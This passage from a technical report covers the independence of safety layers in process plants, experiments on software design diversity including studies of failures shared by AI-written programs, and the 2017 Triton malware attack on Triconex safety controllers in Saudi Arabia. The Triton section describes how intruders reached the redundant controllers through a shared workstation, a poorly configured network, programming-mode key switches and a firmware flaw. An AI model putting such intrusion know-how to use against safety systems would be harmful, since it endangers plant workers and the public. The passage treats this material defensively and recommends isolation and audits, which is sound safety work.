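Norwegian law has a similar but broader rule. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *§ 5 Barriers* requires "sufficient independence between barriers" at petroleum facilities that need more than one barrier. According to the regulator's comment, a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Guidelines Regarding the Management Regulations* (2024) repeat this comment and refer companies to IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 for safety systems. Hostrup (2026), in *Annex K*, a barrier management presentation from the oil company Equinor, cites the rule as part of the regulatory framework.

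The Norwegian rule covers people and procedures as well as equipment, since the regulator defines barrier elements as technical, operational or organisational. It therefore applies when a maintenance crew miscalibrates the instruments of two barriers. Read literally, the regulator's comment is also stricter than clause 9.4, because it rules out shared failure from a single fault, while the clause allows shared failure if the likelihood is sufficiently low. Neither text defines "sufficient", so companies and regulators must still decide what it means case by case.

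### Errors that LOPA's originators report

Bridges and colleagues consider independence the most important rule of LOPA and report that analysts only occasionally break it on purpose. Several errors on their list are still failures of independence, including crediting two BPCS loops without checking the conditions and splitting one SIS function into two. For example, a function may have two sensors, one logic solver and two valves, and either sensor can close both valves. Some organisations model this as two separate functions, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiply the results.

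Treating one system as two independent functions can greatly overstate its risk reduction. If each sensor and valve has a PFD of 0.0044, the logic solver has a PFD of 0.001 and each pair has a β of 10%, the system as one function has a PFD of about 0.0019 and a risk reduction factor of about 520. If the analyst treats it as two independent functions, each has a PFD of 0.0098, and multiplying them gives a risk reduction factor of about 10,500. The second factor is about 20 times the first for the same equipment, because the calculation counts the logic solver twice and ignores the causes of failure that each pair shares.

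An analyst may also credit the same work group twice, for example by crediting one operator for responding to an alarm and a colleague on the same shift for noticing a problem during a round. Bridges and colleagues allow each work group to count only once per scenario.

Dependence can also come from the cause. A water pipe may freeze if its electric heating loses power in cold weather. If power fails once a year and Houston has one freezing week a year, multiplying the failure frequency by the fraction of the year that is freezing gives 0.02 frozen pipes per year. But freezing weather can cause power failures. If it causes all of them, the frequency is once a year, fifty times as high.

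Other errors concern the boundary of a layer. SIL calculations typically cover the instruments but omit the chance that a crew leaves the function in bypass or miscalibrates several sensors. Bridges and colleagues argue that such mistakes can reduce a calculated SIL 3 to an actual SIL 1. If crews left a function with a calculated PFD of 0.0005 in bypass 1% of the time, its PFD would be about 0.0105, just inside the SIL 1 band. Many sites also take PFDs from handbooks without checking them against their own test records, and most have no programme for testing how operators respond to critical alarms.

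These errors all understate risk, but Bridges and colleagues believe companies have more often overestimated it. For example, analysts may assume that a vessel ruptures as soon as the pressure exceeds the relief setting, although rupture would be expected only at three or four times its rated pressure. In some scenarios, overestimating consequences can offset a common cause omitted from the analysis, but analysts cannot rely on the two errors to cancel.

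Their most general objection applies even when the layers share no equipment. The same management controls the maintenance, training and testing of every layer, so the PFDs are likely to rise or fall together. If poor maintenance doubles the PFD of each of the three layers in the heater example, the burst frequency rises eightfold. Bridges and colleagues therefore regard calculated frequencies below 10⁻⁴ per year as meaningless, because at that level errors by people involved in every layer probably outweigh all other risks. Two of the three results for the heater fall below this limit. The exception is the result that counts the trip and the alarm as one layer.

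They support the limit with a comparison from nuclear power. They count five published core meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, or eight if three that they describe as unpublished are included. This gives a rate of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per year, against a predicted 10⁻⁶. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they cite no source for the prediction or the unpublished accidents and concede that they cannot prove how far the uncertainty grows at low frequencies. The limit of 10⁻⁴ is their extrapolation to the chemical industry, and many companies set stricter targets. Foord and colleagues, for instance, use an example target of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year for accidents that kill up to three people.

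Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to trust comparisons between designs more than the absolute numbers. In the heater example, giving the alarm its own transmitter reduces the burst frequency by a factor of about 3.5, however often the pump fails.

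## What design diversity achieves: theory and experiments

Giving an alarm its own transmitter removes a shared device, but two different devices can still contain the same mistake. Design diversity means having separate teams or different methods produce each channel or layer, in an attempt to avoid shared mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from software, where identical copies of a program contain identical faults, so only a different program can offer much protection. Researchers can also run dozens of programs on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

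### N-version programming

Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter selects the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million.

Some systems compare the outputs of two programs instead of voting. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

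Supporters hoped that diversity would also save money. Avizienis suggested that developers could combine versions without formally verifying and validating them first. Another proposal was to buy programs from hobbyists by mail order. Both proposals are safe only if the versions rarely fail on the same inputs, and nobody had tested this rigorously before Knight and Leveson.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

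Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a given circle, and produces 241 yes-or-no results on each run. The students could consult reference books but not each other. Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

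Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already run several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

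The published counts also give the average performance of every possible pair and trio of versions:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, failing only if both fail | 13 | 0.36 |
| Three versions with majority voting | 37 | 1.1 |

A second version therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 54 on average, compared with about 1,900 if the versions failed independently. The benefit is large, but assuming independence overstates it by a factor of about 35.

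Pairs vary widely around the average. Version 25, from Irvine, failed on 97 inputs, and version 3, from Virginia, failed on 94 of the same inputs. Version 3 would be almost useless as a backup for version 25, even though they were written on opposite sides of the country. Their phi is only 0.20 because version 3 also failed on about 2,200 other inputs. With failure rates this unequal, the highest possible phi is 0.21.

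Some of the 45 faults were ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable to index an array. The faults that several programs shared were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computer arithmetic has limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot that the angle they form can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

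Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. The missing 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first failed on every input where the second did. Reading the code for common faults is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs will fail together.

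### The objections and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment repeatedly over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection to Knight and Leveson's experiment was that other experiments had given different results. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Avizienis, Lyu and a colleague had teams write six flight-control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson reply that a voter compares outputs, not faults, and that the UCLA study never tested whether failures were independent. In their own experiment, many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated and lay in different parts of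 the programs. They also point out that identical faults made up a much larger share of the faults found after acceptance at UCLA than of those found before. Testing there may have removed individual slips more effectively than shared misunderstandings.

The critics also blamed casual development by students and an acceptance test of only 200 cases. This is hard to sustain because the students' programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, though the UCLA test cases may have been harder. Knight and Leveson also cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

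The critics also took the length of the UCLA specification, 64 pages against six for Knight–Leveson, as a sign that it gave more scope for diversity. Knight and Leveson argue that it gave less, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values and so left programmers fewer choices. Both programs were small by industrial standards.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger for some applications than for others. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph argued that a voter outputs a wrong result only if the wrong outputs agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. This is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control. But on a railway where any disagreement turns the signals red, different wrong outputs cause a delay rather than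 an accident, so Knight and Leveson's count would overstate the danger.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study in which Kelly himself took part. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method similar to UCLA's, and the programs' failures were again not independent. Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

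Development methods may still affect how often failures coincide. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite later work by Cai and others in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner protocol drastically reduced coincident failures. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied and did not claim that diversity was useless.

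### Why separate teams fail on the same demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that perfect separation of the teams does not make failures independent. Their explanation is that some demands are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version chosen at random from all those that programmers might write fails on demand x. If two teams have no influence on each other, both versions fail on that demand with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

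P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average PFD of one version, so (E[θ])² is the probability that both versions would fail on a demand if they failed independently. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across demands, which is never negative and is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of demands have a θ of 0.001 and the other 10% have a θ of 0.1. Then:

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

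(E[θ])² = 0.000119

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001

The two versions fail together 8.4 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so the pair's risk reduction factor is about 1,000 instead of 8,400. Hard demands are a tenth of the total but cause 92% of each version's failures. When one version fails, the demand is probably hard, so the other version also fails about 9% of the time rather than 1%.

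Removing every failure on the easy demands would lower the PFD of one version by 8% but the joint failure probability by only 0.1%. Halving θ on the hard demands would cut the joint probability to a quarter. A test programme of typical demands can therefore improve both versions while leaving almost all of their coincident failures in place.

Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. If versions failed independently, majority voting among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. With the assumed variation in difficulty across inputs, 17 versions are needed to reach that level.

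Majority voting can increase the probability of failure. If 60% of all possible versions fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as versions are added. Eckhardt and Lee consider such inputs unlikely. A shutdown system that trips when either of two versions demands it would fail on that input with probability 0.36, because both versions would have to fail.

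The model explains the pattern in the Knight–Leveson data, where all versions succeeded on about 98.4% of inputs but as many as eight failed on others. It is less useful for predicting the reliability of a new system, because estimating θ(x) would take many separately written versions of the same program. It also describes only the average pair of versions. A particular pair may never fail on the same demand, or may fail together almost every time either one fails.

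### Forcing the teams to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams draw their versions from the same population, so the same demands are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller generalised it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that use different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes:

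P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative when the demands that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The pair is then more reliable than independence would predict.

Suppose each method has the difficulties from the previous example, with θ equal to 0.1 on a tenth of demands and 0.001 on the rest. Each version's PFD is still 0.0109, and only the overlap between the two sets of hard demands changes.

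| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00100 | 8.4 times |
| Half | 0.00051 | 4.3 times |
| One-tenth | 0.00012 | Equal |
| None | 0.00002 | 0.18 times |

Forcing the teams to differ lowers the risk that both A and B fail, and the risk falls with each row of the table. But their failures are independent only when a demand that is hard for A is no more likely than any other to be hard for B. If half the hard demands still overlap, multiplying the two failure probabilities understates the risk more than fourfold.

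A pair of versions developed by different methods, A and B, is at least as good as the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This is because (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, so E[θA × θB] is never greater than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A manager who cannot tell which method is better therefore loses nothing on average by using both. If one method is known to be much better, however, two versions from that method may beat the mixed pair.

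It is hard to know in practice which differences will change the set of hard demands. Requiring different programming languages may prevent a shared compiler fault, but a student who forgets the 180-degree case will forget it in any language. Nor does any choice of language or tool remove an error in the common specification. A difference is most valuable when it removes a known source of shared difficulty, for example by giving one team an algorithm that never calculates the angle.

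Functional diversity goes further by giving each subsystem different inputs and a different principle of action. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the example of aircraft instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical effects. The instruments' programs solve different problems, so a condition that is difficult for one program may be easy for the other.

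Varying the inputs can give even identical programs a partial defence against design faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software without exact synchronisation. The second copy tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appear only in a particular internal state, which the two copies did not share. When two researchers reran Knight–Leveson programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

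Diversity has drawbacks besides the extra programming. Separating the teams protects against shared programming errors, but it can make shared errors in the requirements more likely. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which the company regarded as an important defence against requirements errors. It used diverse processors instead.

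### Programs written by AI

Language models make extra versions of a program cheap to produce, so three groups of researchers returned to these questions in 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, programs that let a language model write and test code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reports that such repetitions have again found substantial common-mode failure.

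In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, for example, the expected number is one. Programs from different models shared far more failures than expected, and programs from the same model shared more still.

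Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority voting and divided the improvement by what would be expected if the versions failed independently. The ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, and it fell below 0.3 when all the versions came from one model. With five versions, the share of problems solved without any failed tests rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but it would have risen to about 0.95 if failures were independent. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. The researchers also read the code and found that even programs that failed in different patterns often had the same underlying fault.

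Their baseline assumes that all tests in a set are equally difficult, so some of the measured dependence may only reflect that some tests are harder than others. The researchers reduce this effect by analysing ordinary and edge-case tests separately. This correction is not appropriate for an engineer who wants to claim credit, because real demands also vary in difficulty and a coincident failure is just as harmful when a hard demand causes it.

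Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. They took human-written solutions to three number puzzles from an online programming site, all written before language models were in common use. They also had 14 models write solutions in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at five settings of the parameter that controls how much the output varies. Each pair ran on the same 5,000 tests, or 99 for the smallest puzzle. They measured the gain from pairing as the average PFD of single programs divided by the average PFD of pairs.

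Some pairs of programs came from a single source, and others combined a human-written program with an AI-written one. Almeida and colleagues report that combining AI-written programs can improve reliability, especially when the two programs come from different populations. The size of the gain depended on the puzzle, the programming language and the generation settings. They conclude that language models supply many varied programs cheaply but do not eliminate correlated failures.

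Part of the measured gain may also come from the chance of drawing a perfect program, since the pools contained many. If half the programs never failed and the other half all failed on exactly the same demands, a random pair would fail half as often as a random program. That is a gain of 2, even though the faulty programs all fail identically. An engineer who already knows that both programs contain faults cannot count on this part of the gain.

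In the three studies, using several models reduced coincident failures but did not make the versions fail independently. The versions came from models that share much of their training material, and language models also give correlated answers outside programming. The studies used small, precisely specified tasks, and newer models may give different results.

The same mathematics applies when one model writes a program and another checks it. Ghanem proposes measuring how often the checker misses the writer's own faults and dividing this by how often it misses faults that someone else has planted. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If a checker misses 10% of planted faults but 30% of the writer's, the ratio is 3, and multiplying the writer's error rate by the checker's 10% miss rate would understate the number of escaped faults threefold. The comparison works only if an unrelated checker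 would find the planted faults as hard to spot as the writer's.

### What credit diversity can earn

In these experiments, adding different versions improved reliability on average, but the size of the gain varied widely. A second version reduced failures by a factor of about 54 for the average Knight–Leveson pair. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five AI-written versions cut the share of problems not fully solved from 0.12 to 0.09, a factor of only about 1.3. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with industrial programmers, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures, a factor of a little over 3. The IEC 61508 rule for combining elements allows one extra level for two independent elements, which corresponds to a factor of ten. The gains from the AI-written versions and the industrial experiment were both smaller than that.

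The average gain from diversity in earlier projects does not establish how much a new pair of versions will gain. Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-version combinations in the Knight–Leveson data were considerably less reliable than some single versions. If a developer tests one version thoroughly and then adds two weak ones, majority voting could make the system less reliable than the first version alone.

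The alternative is to test the combined system, which takes far more effort than testing its parts. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a PFD of 10⁻³ requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and that each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. If two versions each pass 4,600 demands, multiplying their PFDs gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for the pair, but demonstrating that figure directly would take about 4.6 million demands.

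Measuring the dependence between two versions separately still requires extensive testing. Suppose the first version has a PFD of 10⁻³ and engineers want to know how often the second fails on demands where the first fails. They need about 100,000 demands to observe 100 failures of the first version. If the second version handles all 100 correctly, the 90% upper bound on its failure rate for those demands is about 2.3%. That supports a further risk reduction factor of about 43, not 1,000. The tests must also represent the demands the system will meet in service.

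Such measurements cannot be made at the most extreme targets, such as the usual 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures of airliner systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

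Aviation certification practice is consistent with this caution. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the 1992 civil aviation guidelines let a manufacturer offer software diversity in place of some standard assurance methods only if the manufacturer demonstrates the specific benefit. Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, but their certification did not rely on it.

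## The Triton attack on a safety instrumented system

The calculations so far concern accidental faults, such as a worn valve, a wrong calibration or a programmer's oversight. In 2017, intruders installed malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The security firm Midnight Blue (2018) describes it as the first publicly known malware aimed at industrial safety controllers. Each controller had three processors so that it could keep working if one failed, but any program loaded into the controller runs on all three.

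### Two shutdowns

The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June 2017. E&E News, an energy news service, reported in 2019 that a Schneider Electric Triconex safety controller had taken part of the Petro Rabigh complex offline, although everything seemed to be working normally. Nobody recognised the shutdown as an attack, and the plant restarted.

Accounts conflict about that first diagnosis, and Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) gives both sides. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, said that Schneider had blamed a mechanical failure and should have looked further. Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and that the loss of power had cleared their memory. The laboratory found no fault and returned them.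 But E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists also ran tests at the plant.

A hardware test could not have revealed the cause, because the hardware was sound. The equipment went back into service with the cause still present, as happened with the Norwegian fire dampers that failed the same test twice.

E&E News reports that two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant on the evening of 4 August, while control room engineers saw nothing unusual on their screens. Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August. Gutmanis counted six infected controllers and said all of them had shut down. The controllers' functions included burner management, and he said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

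The plant stayed down for more than a week. A team from Saudi Aramco, a part-owner of Petro Rabigh, found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then the malware itself. Petro Rabigh hired the security firm FireEye to continue the investigation. FireEye published its first report in December 2017. Dragos, another security firm, also published a report that month, *TRISIS Malware* (2017), which states that the firm's analysts had found the malware in mid-November.

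### Attribution and the strength of the evidence

In October 2018, FireEye linked the intrusion with "high confidence" to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. One clue was that someone had read public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. E&E News reports that FireEye conceded it had no specific evidence that the institute built the malware. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2020), sanctioned the institute for activities that undermine cybersecurity. RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reports that the Treasury connected the institute to Triton.

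A US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, in June 2021, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment in March 2022. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* lists charges of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage one, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

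| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Triton infected Triconex controllers and led to the August shutdown | Findings of several investigators, including FireEye and US agencies |
| Triton also caused the June shutdown | The US indictment; the processors' memory was lost |
| The site was Petro Rabigh | Press reports; the indictment names no refinery |
| Six controllers were infected | One investigator's account, repeated in the press |
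| The Russian institute was responsible | US government attribution and FireEye's analysis; an indictment, not a conviction |
| The intruders wanted physical damage | Inference from the malware's design and the intruders' persistence |

According to Hart Energy, the British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia. TechTarget quotes FireEye's argument that the intruders' repeated attempts to deliver working control logic suggest a goal beyond a shutdown. The argument is persuasive because an intruder who wanted only to stop production had easier ways to do so. But Midnight Blue notes that investigators recovered no final program for causing damage.

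### Three processors and one program

The infected controllers use triple modular redundancy. Three main processors run the same control program in parallel, and each has its own clock, power regulation and input and output channels. The processors periodically exchange data and compare their copies of the program. If the data differ, the controller uses the data that two processors agree on and corrects the third. Midnight Blue describes the design as protection against component failures and brief disturbances.

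Majority voting among the three processors protects well against hardware faults. If each processor were faulty on one demand in 1,000, independently of the others, the controller would lose its majority on about three demands in a million, as with three independent programs. Shared causes of hardware faults would reduce this benefit, but much of it would remain.

Voting detects a processor that differs from the other two, but it cannot detect an error that all three share, such as a program with the wrong trip point. This is true whether a careless engineer or an intruder loaded the program.

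### What tripped the plant

According to FireEye's first report, quoted in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*, the August shutdown happened because application code failed a validation check between redundant processors, which sent the controllers to their safe state. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that some attempts to load the malware in the laboratory made at least one main processor fault, which is consistent with the FBI's explanation.

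Comparison between the processors therefore appears to have directly helped to stop the plant. It did so only because something had gone wrong with the malware and the processors no longer matched. If the intruders had made the same change to all three, the comparison would have found no difference.

This makes the comparison an obstacle to attackers, but nobody can say how effective it is. Two shutdowns exposed the malware or could have exposed it. Gutmanis says the intruders also ran their programs several times between June and July, apparently without stopping the plant. Nobody knows how many of those runs reached a controller, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the known cases.

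### What the controllers shared

Four coupling factors let one group of intruders reach so much redundant equipment.

| Coupling factor | What it connected | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Identical firmware | The three processors of a controller, and controllers of the same model | A different model or version in some controllers |
| Engineering workstation | Every controller that it could program | Connection to the safety network only |
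| Network path | Office computers, the control system and the SIS | An isolated safety network |
| Key switch in programming mode | Every controller left in that mode | Key audits and an alarm |

Triton exploited a previously unreported flaw in the controller's firmware, as SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices* reports. Midnight Blue and Dragos had initially written that the malware relied on no such flaw. According to CISA, the sample worked only on firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 of one processor model, so using a mix of models at a site would have limited this particular malware. Using different programs within one controller is harder because its self-check depends on the three copies being identical.

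The workstation was a shared route because engineers use it to load legitimate programs. Access lists of approved computers offer little protection once an intruder controls one of them. CISA warns that the digital signatures in newer models have a similar weakness because the workstation holds the certificates.

The network should have kept the intruders away from the safety system. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* says the malware needs unrestricted access to the safety network, remotely or in person. Gutmanis said that the plant "on paper had a secure architecture", but the firewall in the buffer zone between the office and plant networks was badly configured. A drawing of the network would have supported a claim of separation, even though the installed equipment did not provide it.

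The last safeguard was a physical key on each controller. The key is normally set to "run", and engineers turn it to "program" to load changes. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only controllers left in "program". Once installed, the malware accepted commands in any key position, so turning the key back would not have removed it.

Even a well-managed key switch should get less credit against an intruder than against a random fault. If engineers need programming mode on one day in a hundred, a random fault has a 1% chance of falling on that day, but an intruder with months of access can wait for it. The head of Dragos told Dark Reading that this group had been inside the company's network since 2014.

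### From accidental to deliberate common causes

A beta factor describes how often accidental failures share a cause, but an intruder deliberately looks for a cause that affects every processor. If the intruder compromises one processor through a program that they all run, the probability that a second one also fails can approach 1 instead of staying near β.

Raising β does not repair the calculation, because β is a fraction of a failure rate taken from hardware records, and those records contain no attacks. A separate term is clearer. Let a be the probability that an intruder has already disabled a safety function when a demand arrives:

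PFD = a + (1 − a) × PFD from accidental failures

The calculation is the same as for a function that crews leave in bypass. If a function has an accidental PFD of 0.0005 and an intruder disables it for about five weeks in ten years, the fraction of time it is disabled, a, is 0.01 and the risk reduction factor falls from 2,000 to about 95. More processors can reduce only the accidental PFD, so even perfect hardware would raise the factor no higher than 100.

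A bypass usually shows up in a log or during a proof test, unlike Triton. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the conspirators designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal, so a proof test might not find the fault and end the outage.

The formula also assumes that demands arrive independently of the attack. That is reasonable if the intruder has reached only the SIS, because a safety system does not run the process. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeats a US assessment that a degraded safety system will not cause a properly working process to malfunction. According to the same assessment, serious damage could result if other malware disturbs the process at the same time. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders had also breached the control system. CISA considers it very likely that someone had developed a companion tool for attacking a control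 system, though no such tool is known.

### An intruder in a LOPA calculation

An intruder in both the BPCS and the SIS can trigger the initiating event of a LOPA scenario and disable every programmable layer, which removes several PFDs from the frequency calculation at once.

In the vessel example from the first section, the calculated release frequency was 0.000019 per year. If an intruder gets into the SIS alone and disables the safety function, the frequency is 0.0019 per year for as long as the function stays disabled, the same as without it.

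Suppose instead that an attack on both systems succeeds once in 1,000 years. The intruder raises the pressure through the BPCS, suppresses the alarm, which is assumed to run through the BPCS, and blocks the shutdown. Only the relief layer, with its PFD of 0.1, remains:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

The fired heater from the discussion of protection layers is more vulnerable because all three of its layers are programmable, so the same intruder could defeat them all.

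| Example | Accidents per year, accidental causes only | With one successful attack per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel with a relief layer | 0.000019 | 0.00012 |
| Heater without a mechanical layer | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The vessel now misses its target of 0.0001, and the heater's burst frequency is about a hundred times the original figure. The heater's layers give no protection against the attack, whatever their individual PFDs.

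The attack frequency is invented, and any figure would be hard to defend. The vessel would stay within its target only if successful attacks occurred less than once in about 1,200 years. No plant has records that could support such a rate, and the rate can change with politics or as attack tools spread. FireEye found the same group at a second critical infrastructure facility, and CISA points out that others can study Triton's published files.

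Midnight Blue argues that disabling an SIS does not by itself defeat process safety, because causing an accident requires detailed knowledge of the individual plant. Intruders cannot simply copy the work from one site to the next. This makes such an attack rarer and more difficult, but it does not justify multiplying the PFDs of layers that one intruder can reach.

### The security assessment and separate networks

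IEC 61511 already required a security risk assessment when the attack took place. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition calls for a description of the devices covered, the threats to them (including deliberate attacks and human error), the possible consequences and their likelihood, and any further risk reduction needed. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to be resilient against the identified risks.

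The clause does not convert the result into a PFD or withdraw LOPA credit from layers that share a network, so a company can complete a LOPA and a security assessment without comparing them. A simple way to compare them is to go through each LOPA scenario and remove the layers that an intruder could disable by the same route used to start the scenario. If no layers remain and the consequence is severe, the design needs another layer, however low the original frequency estimate.

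US agencies focus on keeping intruders out. The FBI recommends an isolated safety network whose engineering workstations connect to nothing else. If other systems need SIS data, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting commands in. CISA, FBI and DOE's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) gives similar advice on dividing networks and using one-way links.

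Isolation leaves some routes open because engineers must still load changes, and the FBI tells them to scan every disc and USB drive first. It also suggests an alarm on operator stations whenever a controller is in programming mode. That alarm would have drawn attention to the keys at Petro Rabigh, but operator stations usually belong to the control system, where an intruder might hide it. Regular inspection of the keys does not depend on the control system.

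Software updates address one coupling factor. Schneider fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI reported nearly four years later that older versions were still in use. The FBI also expects that someone could design a similar attack against other makes of SIS.

### Layers without software

A spring-loaded relief valve runs no program, so malware cannot hold it shut. Midnight Blue lists other safeguards that can still work after an SIS is lost, including blast dampers, enclosures, parts designed to break safely and emergency procedures. Analysts can still give these safeguards some credit in scenarios where they can no longer credit the programmable layers.

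Mechanical layers may still deserve less credit in an attack than in an accident. Engineers size a relief valve for particular events, such as one control valve failing open, and an intruder might open several. Mechanical layers also cover only some hazards. A relief valve limits pressure but does not stop a heater tube from overheating. Physical devices also depend on people, as the keys at Petro Rabigh and the closed block valves in the relief valve studies show.

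### One vendor for control and safety

The earlier comparison of integrated and separate control and safety systems dealt mainly with accidental faults, but the choice also affects security. Midnight Blue acknowledges that integrated systems cost less, are easier to use and give more insight into the process. They may also be safer, because a plant that joins products from two suppliers is responsible for configuring and protecting the connection, and because engineers who work with one set of tools may make fewer mistakes.

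Critics answer that the same conveniences are coupling factors, because a shared engineering computer, account or software component gives an intruder one route to both systems. Midnight Blue warns that integration exposes safety systems to networks they were never designed for. Using different products at least forces the intruder to do more work. Triton's makers had to reconstruct an undocumented Triconex protocol, and attacking an unrelated control system would have required a separate effort.

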